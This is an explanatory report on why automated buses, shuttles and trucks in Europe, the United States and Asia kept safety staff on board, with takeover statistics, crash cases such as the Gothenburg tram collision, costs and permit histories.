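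None of this work requires watching the road, and attendants would do it better if they didn't also have to prevent crashes. Copenhagen's metro has only roving stewards. If passenger care had been the main reason for keeping staff on board, shuttle companies could have kept attendants and dropped their driving duties, but the attendants had to keep driving.

### Why the shuttles needed help

A fixed route makes automation easier. Engineers can map every kerb, test each turn hundreds of times and change the street where necessary. In Lauenburg, trees obstructed the satellite signals that the shuttle used to find its position, so engineers put concrete blocks beside the road as landmarks.

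When a delivery van blocks the road, a robotaxi can take the next street, but a bus usually can't if passengers are waiting at the next stop. The Lauenburg shuttle stopped for anything within 20 cm of its body, including overhanging twigs, and parked vehicles regularly brought it to a halt on narrow streets.

The Fairfax shuttle ran for four hours a day, four days a week. In seven months its manufacturer, EasyMile, logged 852 events, or about seven per day of service. There were 449 soft stops, 189 cases in which the operator drove around an obstacle, 148 emergency stops and 66 events at traffic signals. The most common causes researchers identified were oncoming traffic, parked vehicles and pedestrians. They found no cause for many events, though changing foliage or a faulty sensor may explain some. Somebody's safety was at risk in 41 cases, but there were no crashes. EasyMile advertised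 the shuttle as capable of Level 4 in suitable operating domains, but it was clearly not capable of Level 4 on this moderately complex route.

The shuttle averaged about 6 to 8 mph (10 to 13 km/h) on roads with a 25 mph limit. Some drivers lost patience and overtook it, occasionally into oncoming traffic, then cut in so closely that it braked hard. A low speed makes gentle braking possible, but it can also lead to emergency stops. *How automated shuttles handle regular urban traffic?* (Pokorny, Skender and Bjørnskau, 2021) describes similar problems in Norwegian pilots, where some road users overtook dangerously or failed to give way and the shuttles sometimes stopped abruptly.

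Shuttles are sometimes at fault in conflicts with other road users. Researchers filmed shuttles turning right at one junction and found that they failed to give way in 38% of encounters with cyclists going straight on. They found little evidence that people tried to bully the shuttles or exploit their caution.

Staff also stayed on board for more mundane reasons. On a 2.2-mile university campus route, lost signals and battery trouble interrupted service most often. The National Park Service had to suspend service many times when it ran shuttles at Yellowstone and the Wright Brothers memorial in 2021. A research vehicle with open-source software needed 30 takeovers in 236 km of mixed traffic, or about one every 8 km. Problems with perceiving the surroundings caused 40% of the takeovers, and planning problems caused 27%. Some takeovers were unnecessary and happened because the safety driver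 did not trust the vehicle.

Ruter's pilot is a better test of the explanations, because its vehicles had few of a shuttle's limitations. It used five NIO cars with driving technology from the Israeli company Mobileye. The cars could drive at up to 60 km/h, and all passengers were seated. There was no fixed route, and passengers used an app to book trips between about 70 stops in Groruddalen, a valley in the east of Oslo. This was close to a robotaxi service, but a safety operator was always on board.

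The summary of Ruter's report says the cars needed human help only in rare cases, such as crossing a double line to pass an illegally parked car. The chapters on winter, however, say that operators also took over when falling snow reduced visibility, snowbanks stuck out into the road, or snow hid the lane markings. In deep snow the cars still drove themselves for more than 60% of the distance, but the share dropped sharply on days with heavy snow or rain. Ice and wet snow could also cover the sensors, which the operator sometimes had to clean.

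According to Ruter, operators often took over because they were uncertain, or because a hesitant car might confuse other drivers, so many of these takeovers did not mean that the system had failed. Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, which filmed the cars, also warns that takeovers during validation may reflect test procedures and be weak evidence about routine service. Even so, a company could hardly remove the operator from a car that a person still had to drive for up to 40% of the distance in deep snow. Weather explains part of the difference between Oslo and Phoenix, since Waymo's main cities get very little snow.

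### How much driving would show that a bus is safe?

A driverless bus that has never had a serious crash may just have been lucky, so its true crash rate could still be well above zero. A simple formula, the rule of three, gives the highest plausible rate given that record.

If serious crashes happen independently at an average rate of *r* per kilometre, the chance of having none in *n* kilometres is e^(−*rn*). This chance is below 5% when *r* is greater than about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the approximate 95% upper limit on the rate after *n* kilometres without a serious crash.

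The automated shuttles at Zurich Airport have driven about 15,000 km. Even if they have had no serious crashes, the upper limit on their serious crash rate is one per 5,000 km, or 200 per million km. The shuttles are almost certainly much safer than that, but their mileage alone can't show it. Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles (about 437 million km) without a human driver, some 29,000 times as far as the shuttles.

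To show a rate below one serious crash per million kilometres, a bus would need to drive three million kilometres without one. A city bus that covers 60,000 km a year would take 50 years to do this, and a slow shuttle that covers 80 km a day, 300 days a year, would take 125 years. Waymo's fleet drives that distance in less than four days.

One serious crash per million kilometres is also a lenient standard. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have about 0.13 serious crashes per million kilometres. Showing that a bus has a lower rate would take about 23 million kilometres without a serious crash, which one city bus would need nearly 400 years to drive.

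A footnote to the EU regulation on EUR-Lex gives an even stricter guide figure for new automated vehicles: one death per ten million hours of operation. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to run for 30 million hours without a death to show that it meets this figure. A thousand buses, each in service for 4,000 hours a year, would take seven and a half years. At an average of 15 mph, Waymo's whole driverless record comes to about 18 million hours, so even Waymo couldn't have shown this by counting deaths. The regulation lets manufacturers use other measures and methods.

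No company can use driverless mileage to prove that a vehicle is safe before removing the driver. Waymo had hardly any when it opened its service in Phoenix, so a lack of driverless mileage doesn't explain why operators kept staff on shuttles for longer.

Unlike Waymo, companies running shuttles mostly couldn't combine what they learned from many similar vehicles. By March 2020 researchers had found 118 past, current or planned pilots of automated buses in Europe, mostly using small, slow vehicles on short routes. These pilots used different vehicles and software, so a thousand trouble-free kilometres in one town were weak evidence that a different shuttle would do as well in another. Hard braking and near misses happen more often than crashes and can reveal problems much sooner, but only if everyone records them in the same way. In Fairfax, neither the manufacturer nor the company running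 the service had a system for using the operators' interventions to improve the software.

The rule of three also gives every kilometre the same weight. A shuttle at 10 km/h on a closed road can do far less harm than a bus at 60 km/h among cyclists, so a regulator can reasonably accept less mileage for the shuttle, although the same record would not justify moving the shuttle to a busier street.

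### Small fleets, short grants and failing suppliers

Removing the driver saves much more per passenger in a taxi than on a bus. Suppose a driver costs €30 an hour. If a taxi makes two trips an hour, the driver accounts for €15 of each fare. If 40 people board a bus in an hour, the driver costs 75 cents per passenger. A robotaxi company therefore has a stronger reason to spend heavily on removing the driver than the operator of a busy bus route has.

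Small shuttles have the opposite problem, because they carry too few passengers to justify the cost of a staff member. The bus in Lauenburg had room for up to 61 people, five to six times as many as the shuttle, and was twice as fast. It could therefore provide about 12 times as much passenger transport with one staff member on board. On the 2.2-mile campus route, the shuttle carried 565 passengers in 825 trips. The shuttles in the two national parks carried about four riders per trip, but most people rode them for fun.

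CAVForth, a Scottish trial, avoided this problem by using full-size buses. In May 2023 the bus company Stagecoach began running five automated single-deckers on a 23 km route across the Forth Road Bridge, between Fife and Edinburgh Park. The project's partners had designed the buses for Level 4 and planned for up to 10,000 passenger journeys a week.

Each bus had a safety driver at the wheel and a "bus captain" who helped passengers board. An ordinary bus on the same route would have needed only a driver, so automation doubled the staff. This made sense for a trial because the safety driver could concentrate on the road. But combining the two jobs would only have matched the staffing of an ordinary bus, so the service couldn't save any labour until the partners removed both.

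Too few people used the service. Stagecoach had reduced it to a single automated bus during 2024 and withdrew it on 14 February 2025. The British government had contributed £4.35 million to the original project, and the partners had secured a further £10.4 million to extend the route to Dunfermline. The trial showed that a large bus could drive itself on fast roads with a person ready to take over, but it ended before showing whether the bus could operate without that person.

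Ruter's pilot cost NOK 69.5 million, or nearly NOK 14 million for each of its five cars. A grant from Enova, a Norwegian state body that funds climate technology, covered 25% of the eligible costs, and Ruter paid the rest. The cars drove for about 9,000 hours, so the pilot cost roughly NOK 7,700 an hour. A regular service would cost less, since the total includes maps, the vehicles and adapting the software. But Ruter had only five cars over which to spread such costs, whereas Waymo has thousands.

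Ruter estimates that a fleet of 500 vehicles would require an investment of NOK 2 to 2.8 billion and cost NOK 460 to 790 million a year to run, or about NOK 0.9 to 1.6 million per vehicle. Staff would remain a large expense even if none were on board, because people would still have to monitor, assist, clean and repair the vehicles.

Public authorities also depend on suppliers that may not last as long as the project. Navya, the French company that made the shuttles in Las Vegas and Lauenburg, entered receivership in early 2023 before new owners took it over. Local Motors, the American maker of the shuttles at Yellowstone, closed in January 2022. In Columbus, the firm that employed the operators shut down during the pandemic, and the city had to replace it before the shuttles could carry passengers again.

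When a shuttle manufacturer goes bankrupt, it delays deliveries and can leave nobody to correct software faults, supply sensors and keep the safety documents up to date. A town with two shuttles can hardly do this work itself, so keeping a trained person on board is a comparatively cheap safeguard.

Responsibility for a shuttle or bus is also more divided than responsibility for a robotaxi. Waymo develops the driving system, runs the service and decides when a car is ready to drive without a specialist on board, if the regulator agrees. In Oslo, NIO built the cars, Mobileye supplied the technology, the Danish company Holo owned and operated them, and Ruter paid for the service. The roads administration approved driving with a safety operator on board, and later allowed passengers. Each organisation has a reason to keep the operator until another proves that the car can drive without one.

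A public operator has less to gain than a robotaxi company from being first, because it has no investors who will make a fortune if the technology works. It also has to serve children, frail people and drunk people on the same bus, and it answers to politicians if one of them gets hurt. This duty of care is a good reason for caution, but it can also lead an operator to keep a safety driver who does little good. Before starting a trial, an authority should say what evidence would let it remove the driver.

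In the United States, federal rules were another obstacle to removing staff from shuttles. They required the shuttle in Fairfax to keep an operator on board at all times.

### The shortage of drivers

A shortage of bus drivers creates pressure to remove staff sooner. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* gives the shortage as a reason for automation, because older and disabled people often depend on public transport to reach doctors and social events. If a route has no driver, the alternative to an automated bus is no bus, so a service that is slow or sometimes makes passengers wait for help from a control room may still be an improvement.

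But while staff remain on board, a trial makes the shortage slightly worse. Columbus hired ten operators for two shuttles. CAVForth put two people on a bus that normally needs one. Ruter wanted operators who could drive, test software, maintain the cars and host passengers, and people with all these skills are harder to find than bus drivers. Ruter expects to need safety operators for the foreseeable future, even in a larger service, because someone has to check new areas and software updates.

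The shortage matters most for services with many small vehicles. Ruter's long-term plans draw on a 2019 simulation in which 20,000 to 30,000 shared automated vehicles replace most private cars in the Oslo region. With a staff member in each vehicle, the service would need at least 20,000 staff on duty whenever the whole fleet was on the road.

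## Where do buses and shuttles run without a driver on board?

The clearest example of a public bus with no staff on board is line 301 in Tampere, Finland, which has carried passengers that way since June 2026. Stavanger in Norway has approval to run a much larger bus without a safety driver, but a host still rides with the passengers, according to news reports. Shuttles for workers at Zurich and Tallinn airports run with nobody on board to supervise them. Most other European services still carry a safety driver, and a trial in Gothenburg lost its permit even though it had one.

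### Tampere: a small bus with nobody on board

Line 301 is a feeder route on which small automated buses run between Hervantajärvi and Lintuhytti, connecting with a tram line into the city. The buses had safety drivers from November 2025 until 24 June 2026, when they began running without them, as Kaleva's *Robottibussit huristelevat nyt Tampereella ilman turvakuljettajia* (2026) reported that day.

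Each bus in Tampere follows a set route at low speed among other traffic and carries up to 12 people, who must stay seated and wear seat belts. In *Driverless robot bus*, the city's own account, Tamminen warns other road users to keep their distance because the bus may stop very quickly. Tampere has avoided the risk of standing passengers falling by giving up standing room, which is easier to do on a feeder line than on a busy city route.

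Passengers validate their tickets at a machine by the door and can reach the control room through an emergency call system. Staff there follow the bus in real time over a permanent audio and video connection and can intervene, though neither Tamminen nor CIVITAS's *Fully automated robot bus in Tampere’s public transport system* specifies whether they can steer it or only stop it and let it continue. Their work is more like a metro controller's than that of Waymo's agents, who mostly wait for requests.

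Tampere bases its case for removing the safety drivers on test results and about seven months of service. That is long enough to learn how the buses handle the junctions and parked cars on one slow route, but much too short to measure their crash rate. CIVITAS reports that three more vehicles will join the fleet and that the aim is for remote staff to monitor several at once. Assigning one observer to each bus would not reduce the number of people needed to supervise the fleet.

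### Stavanger: no driver, but probably a host

Stavanger's bus is much closer to an ordinary city bus. It is a Karsan e-ATAK, a Turkish electric bus 8.3 metres long with room for up to 52 passengers. The American-Turkish company Adastec supplies its driving software. The local transport authority, Kolumbus, says the bus began running between the city centre and the concert hall on 10 May 2022. Vy, Norway's state-owned rail and bus company, operates it.

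The first route in Stavanger was 2.6 km long. In 2023 the service expanded to include traffic lights and a tunnel of about 800 metres, according to Urban Transport Magazine's *Stavanger as a European real-world testbed*. The bus shares the road with other traffic and reaches 40 km/h. Computer Weekly's *Norway’s autonomous bus moves into the fast lane* reported that the share of driving the bus did itself rose from about 85% to 99% while it still had a safety driver. If that share refers to distance, the safety driver was still driving about 26 metres of each 2.6 km trip on average.

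In April 2026, the Norwegian Public Roads Administration approved a bus in Stavanger to run without a safety driver. Its director, Gry Johansen, said the bus had reacted correctly to pedestrians at crossings and behaved at least as well as a good driver, and that the risk assessments were positive. Pplware's *Autocarro autónomo transporta pessoas pela primeira vez sem condutor na Noruega*, which draws on the broadcaster NRK, describes a route from Gausel past the university hospital to the university, with trips timed to suit the hospital's shifts. According to Urban Transport Magazine, the approval covers only selected sections of the line. The transport minister said Stavanger's bus-only roads make automation easier.

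Reports disagree about whether any staff are on board. IAA Transportation's *Unsupervised Autonomous Scheduled Bus* (2026) says the permit removed the requirement for an attendant. But Tu.no's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026) says someone still rides along, not to drive but to help passengers and deal with unforeseen problems. Staunstrup's *Norge blir först i Europa med förarlös buss* (2026) also describes a host, but it links to Tu.no's article, so it does not independently confirm the claim. Both versions could be true if the permit allows the bus to run without staff and the operators have chosen to keep a host. Awan's *Norway launches autonomous bus operations without safety driver* (2026) describes the permission more narrowly, as allowing the bus to run without a safety driver "behind the wheel".

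Control-room operators watch through the bus's cameras over a 5G network and help when the bus sends a request. The bus also needs their permission to change lanes or overtake, Tu.no reports. With this remote assistance, the bus could get past a parked van without a driver on board if an operator responds promptly. Olav Madland, chief executive of Applied Autonomy, which makes the control-room software, told Awan that one operator can oversee several vehicles. The Stavanger project cannot yet test that claim properly because it has only one vehicle, according to Urban Transport Magazine.

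The date when ordinary passengers could first ride without a safety driver is also uncertain. In April, the bus first carried passengers with nobody at the wheel, as a test, and Pplware expected it to open to everyone in May. Karsan had been aiming for the third quarter of the year, according to Sustainable Bus' *Norwegian authority approves driverless Karsan e-Atak operation without safety driver*. On 22 July, Tu.no reported that driving without a safety driver would start later that month, on a considerably longer route. The May opening was therefore probably delayed, and the April approval did not mark the start of regular service.

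### Two airports

Zurich Airport removed the safety driver from its shuttles in stages. The driver first sat in the front seat, then moved to the rear with only an emergency stop. In September 2026, the shuttles began running without a safety driver on board.

The middle stage, in which a person rides in the back with an emergency stop, produces better evidence than a trial with somebody at the wheel. The person cannot steer round an obstacle or correct the vehicle's position in its lane, so the system has to do both. If the person hardly ever needs the emergency stop, the operator learns something about how the shuttle would perform alone. This stage is safe only where stopping is nearly always an adequate response.

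At Tallinn Airport, the Estonian company Auve Tech runs eight-passenger shuttles without a driver on board for the aircraft maintenance company Magnetic MRO. They carry workers, tools and equipment between hangars along set routes, where they meet aircraft and service vehicles but no city traffic. Testing began in 2023 and commercial operation in 2025. In August 2026 the authorities gave permission to remove the safety operators, and the companies demonstrated the service in October, according to AviationPros' *Autonomous Shuttles Begin Driverless Airside Operations at Tallinn Airport*.

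The shuttles cover about 1,000 km a week and, by Auve Tech's figures, drive 99.9% of it autonomously. If the percentage refers to distance, people drive about one kilometre a week. Each shuttle still has its own remote supervisor, but Auve Tech is working on systems that would let one person oversee several shuttles.

Auve Tech calls this the first authorised passenger service at a European airport without a safety operator on board. The service was authorised a month before Zurich's shuttles stopped carrying a staff member, so the claim may be correct. It is weak evidence about city buses, because an airport, like a mine, can decide who enters and train them.

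### Gothenburg: a crash with a safety driver on board

Gothenburg used the same bus model, software supplier and operator as Stavanger. The regional transport authority, Västtrafik, wanted to see how the bus would handle complex city traffic. A safety driver was always on board.

The project's original route ran for 5 km through the Gårda district, with seven stops (Brussels Signal, 2026). In October 2025, before the project had carried any passengers, an incident during a test drive there led to a damage claim. The Machine Record's *An incident with Vy's autonomous bus on Underåsgatan in Gothenburg* reports that Vy afterwards asked Adastec whether the problem lay only in obstacle avoidance, and whether the bus would be safe once the mount for its laser sensor had been replaced. The operator's published report does not describe what happened.

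The traffic on the Gårda route was too complex for the technology, so the project moved to a 2.6 km route between Gustaf Adolfs Torg and Chalmers, according to magyarbusz.info's *Swedish Transport Authority Halts Gothenburg Autonomous Bus Project* (2026). A trip took 12 to 15 minutes, at an average of 10 to 13 km/h. The bus ran there without passengers from March and opened to the public on 25 May 2026.

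About an hour after the first passenger trip, Vy's bus in Gothenburg was driving itself down Aschebergsgatan with a tram behind it. The safety driver pressed the brake lightly as an amphibious tour bus approached from the other direction. When the tour bus passed close to the centre line, the automated system braked hard. The bus stopped from 27 km/h in 2.84 seconds. The tram, which had been about 12 metres behind at 28 km/h, hit it at about 22 km/h. Nobody was seriously hurt, though passengers went to hospital to be checked. These details come from Vy's internal investigation, which the Swedish Transport Agency released in November. The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg* summarises it.

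The braking appears not to have been extreme. The figures imply an average deceleration of about 2.6 m/s², which is within the range bus drivers normally use, and a stopping distance of about 11 metres. The tram therefore had about 23 metres to stop. If its driver had reacted within a second, braking at 2 m/s² would have been enough. If the driver had taken two seconds, the tram would have needed more than 4 m/s², which is very hard braking for a tram.

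Karsan concluded that its bus had behaved correctly and that the tram had followed too closely. Vy agreed in its report that the tram probably did not keep enough distance, but added that the hard braking may have disrupted traffic. Both points seem fair. Drivers expect a bus to stop for a passenger or a red light, but a tour bus that stays on its own side of the road gives them no reason to expect one. A tram also cannot swerve as a car can.

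### Why the permit went anyway

The agency revoked the permit in early July, as Ålandstidningen's *Självkörande buss krockade* (2026) reported on 3 July. By then the agency had reviewed documents, inspected the site and assessed the technology. It said the accident was not the only reason for its decision.

The agency's main concern was that the safeguards had not worked. During the approval process, it had found weaknesses in how the bus behaved in some traffic situations and in the safety driver's ability to intervene. Vy made changes, and the trial went ahead. Vy's own risk assessments had also foreseen the kind of situation that led to the crash, and relied on the safety driver to take control. When the situation arose on the first day with passengers, the driver did not take control. A trial permit depends on such safeguards, so the agency could reasonably withdraw it without deciding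 that the bus had caused the collision.

The planned measure was also poorly suited to the problem. A safety driver can add braking when the system brakes too little or too late, but preventing unnecessary braking is much harder because the driver has to take over before it starts. At the average deceleration in Gothenburg, the bus would have lost 40% of its speed by the time a driver reacted, assuming the manufacturers' average reaction time of 1.14 seconds for takeovers. To be sure of avoiding the crash, the driver would have had to take control every time a large vehicle approached with a tram close behind, which could leave little automated driving to test on a street with tram tracks.

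Västtrafik ended the trial permanently in September. Its development manager for new mobility, Per Nyrenius, told Bussmagasinet that traffic in central Gothenburg is too complex for the current technology. By then the project had given up one route and lost its permit on another, so there was more evidence for his conclusion than one rear-end collision. Robotaxis manage dense traffic elsewhere, but Nyrenius was talking about the technology Västtrafik had tried. Västtrafik still wants to test automated vehicles with new partners. It sees a use for them in places and at times where timetabled buses work badly, which would be a very different job from driving in traffic with trams.

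Staunstrup reports that the Norwegian roads authority said the crash did not change the risks in Stavanger. The authority had good reasons to treat the two cities differently, since Stavanger has no trams and the bus had run there for four years. But a car or a cyclist can also follow a bus too closely. Figures on how often the Stavanger bus brakes hard without need would be more reassuring than the lack of trams, particularly now that nobody is at the wheel to smooth out its driving.

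### Services that still carry a safety driver

Germany has several well-funded services, and all of the following keep a trained person on board.

In July 2026, Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia began carrying registered residents of Hamburg in up to five electric ID Buzz vans, and it planned to have ten. A safety monitor in every van can intervene. Passengers book free shared rides through an app and board at designated stops. The service covers about four square miles (10 km²) and should grow to around 14 (36 km²), according to *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* (Popa, 2026).

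The KIRA project near Frankfurt has the fastest vehicles. Its six cars began carrying test users around Langen and Egelsbach in 2025, at up to 130 km/h. Köllinger (2025), in *KIRA project launches Germany’s first autonomous public transport shuttles*, writes that a safety driver is always on board during the pilot, while technical staff monitor the driving from a control centre. At 130 km/h a car covers 36 metres every second, so a stop in the lane would be far more dangerous than on Tampere's feeder route. The pilot was to last until the end of 2025, with an extension planned.

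Munich's three minibuses in Gern are at an earlier stage, and their trial began without passengers.

The conditions for removing these people are vague. In Munich and at KIRA, the safety driver stays for the length of the trial or pilot phase, and Popa mentions no condition for Hamburg. None of the three has announced a measurable target, such as a maximum number of takeovers per 1,000 km. The legal condition, a permit for regular Level 4 operation, is clearer, but nobody in Germany had one in April 2026.

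An electric minibus with eight seats ran in Turin from October 2025 to March 2026, always with a safety operator on board. It carried about 1,000 passengers over 1,280 km without an accident. But the operator took control 640 times, on average once every 2 km, and the bus braked abruptly 471 times, or once every 2.7 km, according to Moise (2026) in *Italia testează transportul public al viitorului*.

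At an average of 10 km/h, the Turin operator would have taken over about five times an hour. A control room could easily handle five requests for help an hour from a stationary vehicle, but it could not replace an operator who has to take over a moving one. Moise notes that the total number of takeovers doesn't separate system errors from precautions. Nearly 90% of the passengers were satisfied, though about a quarter thought somebody should be on board.

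In Oslo, Ruter and the operator Holo planned to switch from their five test cars to the ID Buzz model that Moia uses. Mobileye (2025), which supplies the driving system, expected the switch as early as spring 2026. Ruter still expects to need safety operators with the new vehicles.

Britain has more projects. *Hands off* (Flaherty, 2025) lists shuttle trials in Cambridge, Belfast harbour, Sunderland, Milton Keynes and the area between Solihull and Coventry. The new passenger permits could let some of them run without a safety driver, but having a permit scheme doesn't mean that such a service is running yet.

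### How many "firsts" are there?

Stavanger's bus is the first large bus in Europe to run in scheduled service on public roads without a safety driver. News reports often call it Europe's first driverless bus, but small buses near Rotterdam have run without drivers in their own lane since 1999. In 2021 the French authorities allowed an EasyMile shuttle to run with no operator on board on a short public road at a hospital campus in Toulouse.

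Valence, also in France, may have a driverless shuttle too. The vehicle, from the Chinese company WeRide, runs for 3.3 km between the railway station, a long-stay car park and a business park where nearly 3,000 people work. It travels at up to 40 km/h and can go round obstacles. The local operator, Beti, has software that reacts to alerts and can stop the vehicle. According to Flaherty, the partners obtained a driverless permit in three months and planned to remove the safety operator in July 2025. The permit and plan do not prove that they did so, but if they kept to the plan, Valence had a driverless shuttle almost a year before Tampere did.

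Japan started even earlier, in May 2023, when small electric carts began a Level 4 service in the town of Eiheiji. They follow a guide line at up to 12 km/h along about 2 km of a former railway that is now a path for walkers and cyclists. No staff member is on board, and one person can oversee three carts remotely. In October 2023 a cart hit an unattended bicycle at the side of the path. Nobody was hurt, and the service resumed in March 2024 after engineers had improved the cart's ability to recognise such objects. The crash was clearly the system's fault, but its consequences were less lasting than those of the crash in Gothenburg. Because the carts run at low speed on a path without cars, the operator could correct one fault and expect the rest of the safety case to hold.

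Japan's larger buses have kept more staff. A mid-size bus in Hitachi has run at Level 4 on a dedicated busway since February 2025, but its supervisor rides on board, which Japanese law allows.

In the United States, May Mobility began running minivans with nobody at the wheel in Sun City, an Arizona retirement community, in December 2023, and in Peachtree Corners, Georgia, in 2025. These vehicles carry a few seated passengers between set stops and are technically closer to robotaxis than to buses. Even so, May Mobility removed the driver from a shuttle service in ordinary traffic well before Europe's recent cases.

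In July 2025, a WeRide shuttle in Singapore began running without a safety officer on a short loop around a resort on the island of Sentosa. Shuttles in Punggol, a residential district with ordinary city traffic, started with safety operators on board.

China's national guidelines require a driver or safety officer on every automated city bus. Fanatik's *Premieră în Europa, autobuzul autonom devine realitate în Norvegia* describes line B888 in Shenzhen, which received approval in August 2025, as a Level 4 bus line without drivers, but this probably means only that the system does the driving. The route is about 5.7 km long, takes 25 to 30 minutes and includes left turns across oncoming traffic with no separate signal.

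The Gulf had driverless passenger vehicles as early as 2010, when small pods began running on a separate track beneath the buildings of Masdar City, Abu Dhabi. More recently, Flaherty listed the United Arab Emirates among five countries where WeRide holds driverless permits, along with China, Singapore, France and the United States. Some of these permits are for cars, so the list does not show that WeRide runs buses without staff on board in all five countries.

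### The services compared

| Service | Vehicle | Route and traffic | Who watches, and what they may do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampere, line 301 | Small bus, 12 belted passengers | Fixed feeder route, low speed, other traffic | Remote staff watch constantly and can intervene | No staff on board since 24 June 2026 |
| Stavanger | Bus for up to 52 | Fixed route, 40 km/h, other traffic, tunnel | Host helps passengers; control room approves lane changes and overtaking | Approved April 2026; regular start expected in late July |
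| Zurich Airport | Shuttle | Airport site | Formerly a person in the rear with an emergency stop | No staff on board since September 2026 |
| Tallinn Airport | Shuttle for 8 workers | Set routes between hangars | One remote supervisor per shuttle | Authorised August 2026, demonstrated in October |
| Gothenburg | Same model as Stavanger | 2.6 km, city traffic with trams | Safety driver, full control | Permit revoked July 2026, trial ended in September |
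| Hamburg, Moia | Vans for shared rides | About 10 km² of city streets | Safety monitor, can intervene | Passenger pilot since July 2026 |
| Munich, Gern | Three electric minibuses | City district | Safety driver, full control | Permit August 2026; no passengers at first |
| KIRA, near Frankfurt | Six cars | Suburbs and fast roads, up to 130 km/h | Safety driver and control centre | Passengers since 2025; extension planned |
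| Turin | Minibus with 8 seats | City streets | Safety operator, took over 640 times | Ended March 2026 |
| Valence | WeRide shuttle | 3.3 km, up to 40 km/h | Remote monitoring, can stop the vehicle | Removal of operator planned for July 2025 |
| Eiheiji | Small carts | 2 km path without cars, 12 km/h | One remote person for up to three carts | No staff on board since May 2023 |
| Sentosa | WeRide shuttle | Short loop at a resort | No safety officer on board | Since July 2025 |
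| Sun City | Minivans | Set stops in a residential area | Remote assistants advise; the van drives itself | Nobody at the wheel since December 2023 |

The vehicles with no staff on board are all small, and their passengers can sit. They keep to a fixed route, a few set stops or a small area that engineers could study in detail before removing the staff. None is a large city bus with people standing in the aisle. The Stavanger service comes closest, but reports describe a host on board.

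Separation from other traffic helps but isn't essential. Eiheiji's carts run on a path without cars and Tallinn's shuttles stay inside an airport, while Tampere's buses and May Mobility's minivans share the road with ordinary drivers. Low speed is also common, but with so few cases it is hard to tell which features are necessary. Most suppliers of automated shuttles build small, slow vehicles, so these would probably have been the first to run without staff on board even if a larger bus could have managed the same route.

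The time spent with a safety driver ranges from about seven months in Tampere to almost four years in Stavanger. Gothenburg could not rely only on experience with the same model of bus in Norway, because much of the evidence for removing a driver is specific to local junctions, sightlines and traffic habits.

Driverless shuttles still have more remote staff per vehicle than Waymo's robotaxis. Tallinn has one supervisor for each shuttle and Eiheiji has one for up to three carts, while Waymo has one agent on duty for about 43 cars.

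## Is freight easier to automate than passenger transport?

Driverless trucks came to American roads later than driverless taxis, although freight might seem easier to automate because there are no passengers who could fall when the vehicle brakes. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service in 2020. Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, first ran trucks on a highway without a driver in April 2025 and put somebody back in the driver's seat within weeks.

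The answer depends on the kind of freight. A truck crossing Texas on an interstate has little in common with a box truck running between a warehouse and a few shops, or a parcel van crossing a Chinese suburb at 40 km/h.

### What an empty vehicle makes easier

A vehicle with nobody on board can brake as hard as its tyres and load allow. It also doesn't need anyone to put out a ramp, settle a quarrel or lead an evacuation.

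A stopped truck can also wait. Two hours on the shoulder delays the goods, but there are no passengers who might fall ill or try to force the doors. Many loads can leave at 1 a.m. as easily as at 7 a.m., so a company can choose quiet hours and keep its trucks in the depot in bad weather. Bad weather limited Aurora's driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, according to Aurora, and few people would rely on a bus limited that often. Aurora says it has since validated its trucks for rain, fog and strong wind.

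A vehicle that carries only goods doesn't need seats, airbags or a windscreen. In 2020 the American company Nuro obtained a federal exemption for a small delivery vehicle without mirrors or a windscreen, years before Zoox obtained one to charge passengers for rides in a car without a steering wheel.

People outside the vehicle need as much protection as before. In the United States, more than four in five people killed in crashes involving large trucks are outside the truck, mostly in cars. With the cab empty, there is also nobody to smell an overheating brake or hear a tyre coming apart.

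### What a heavy truck makes harder

A vehicle's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 36-tonne truck at 105 km/h has about 15.3 million joules, while a 3-tonne shuttle at 20 km/h has about 46,000. The truck is 12 times as heavy and 5.25 times as fast, so it has roughly 330 times as much energy. The truck would have to fall 43 metres to reach its speed, and the shuttle 1.6 metres.

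For a pedestrian, speed matters much more than mass, since both the truck and the shuttle are far heavier than a person. Mass matters when a truck hits other vehicles. If the truck hits a stationary 1.5-tonne car and the two move on together, the car is suddenly travelling at about 101 km/h, compared with about 13 km/h if the shuttle hits it.

If the truck brakes at 4.5 m/s² on a dry road, after half a second for its computers and air brakes to respond, it stops in about 109 metres. On a wet road, at 2.5 m/s², it needs about 185 metres. At 185 metres, a strip of tyre 30 cm high fills less than a tenth of a degree of the truck's view. A laser sensor with beams a tenth of a degree apart might hit it with one beam or miss it, but at 50 metres about three beams would hit it. Better sensors can solve much of this problem, and at night they can detect things well beyond the reach of a human driver's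 dipped headlights.

A trailer adds problems that a bus or car doesn't have. If the tractor slows more than the trailer, the trailer pushes it from behind, and on a slippery road the two can fold together. The load changes from trip to trip, so the same brake pressure doesn't always slow the truck at the same rate. In a tight turn, the trailer's wheels cut inside the tractor's path. Trucking companies also swap trailers often, and most trailers carry no sensors, so the system has to rely on sensors on the cab to detect what is behind it.

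A highway is also a bad place to stop. Drivers behind approach at nearly 30 metres per second, and some won't realise in time that the truck is stationary. Xiaodi Hou, founder of the Houston company Bot Auto, told Fox News (*Humanless big rig completes first US freight run*) that the company's truck must stay safe for a full minute without any human noticing or reacting. Hou said it sometimes has to drive on briefly to find a safer place to stop. At 105 km/h, a truck covers 1.75 km in a minute. If a component fails, the truck needs backup steering, brakes and power to reach the shoulder, and the truck maker has to build much of that equipment.

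### Aurora and the observer in the cab

Aurora began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston on 27 April 2025. Some trips had a person in the back seat and others had nobody on board, according to Land Line's *Aurora says DOT has approved its warning device exemption*. On 16 May Aurora announced that it would put a person back in the driver's seat because Paccar, which made the trucks, had requested it, citing prototype parts in the vehicles. Aurora said the trucks could operate safely without the person.

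This observer "does not operate" the truck and has no responsibility to do so, according to MarketBeat's account of Aurora's explanation to investors. The trucks were still driverless under SAE International's definition, and Aurora kept counting the miles that way. That is defensible, but an observer sitting behind a working steering wheel will probably grab it if they see a crash coming. The miles would be better evidence if Aurora published how often observers touched the controls.

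As in Ruter's pilot in Oslo, different companies supplied the vehicle (Paccar) and the driving system (Aurora). Paccar had good reason for caution, since it would share the blame if a prototype part failed, even if Aurora's software drove well.

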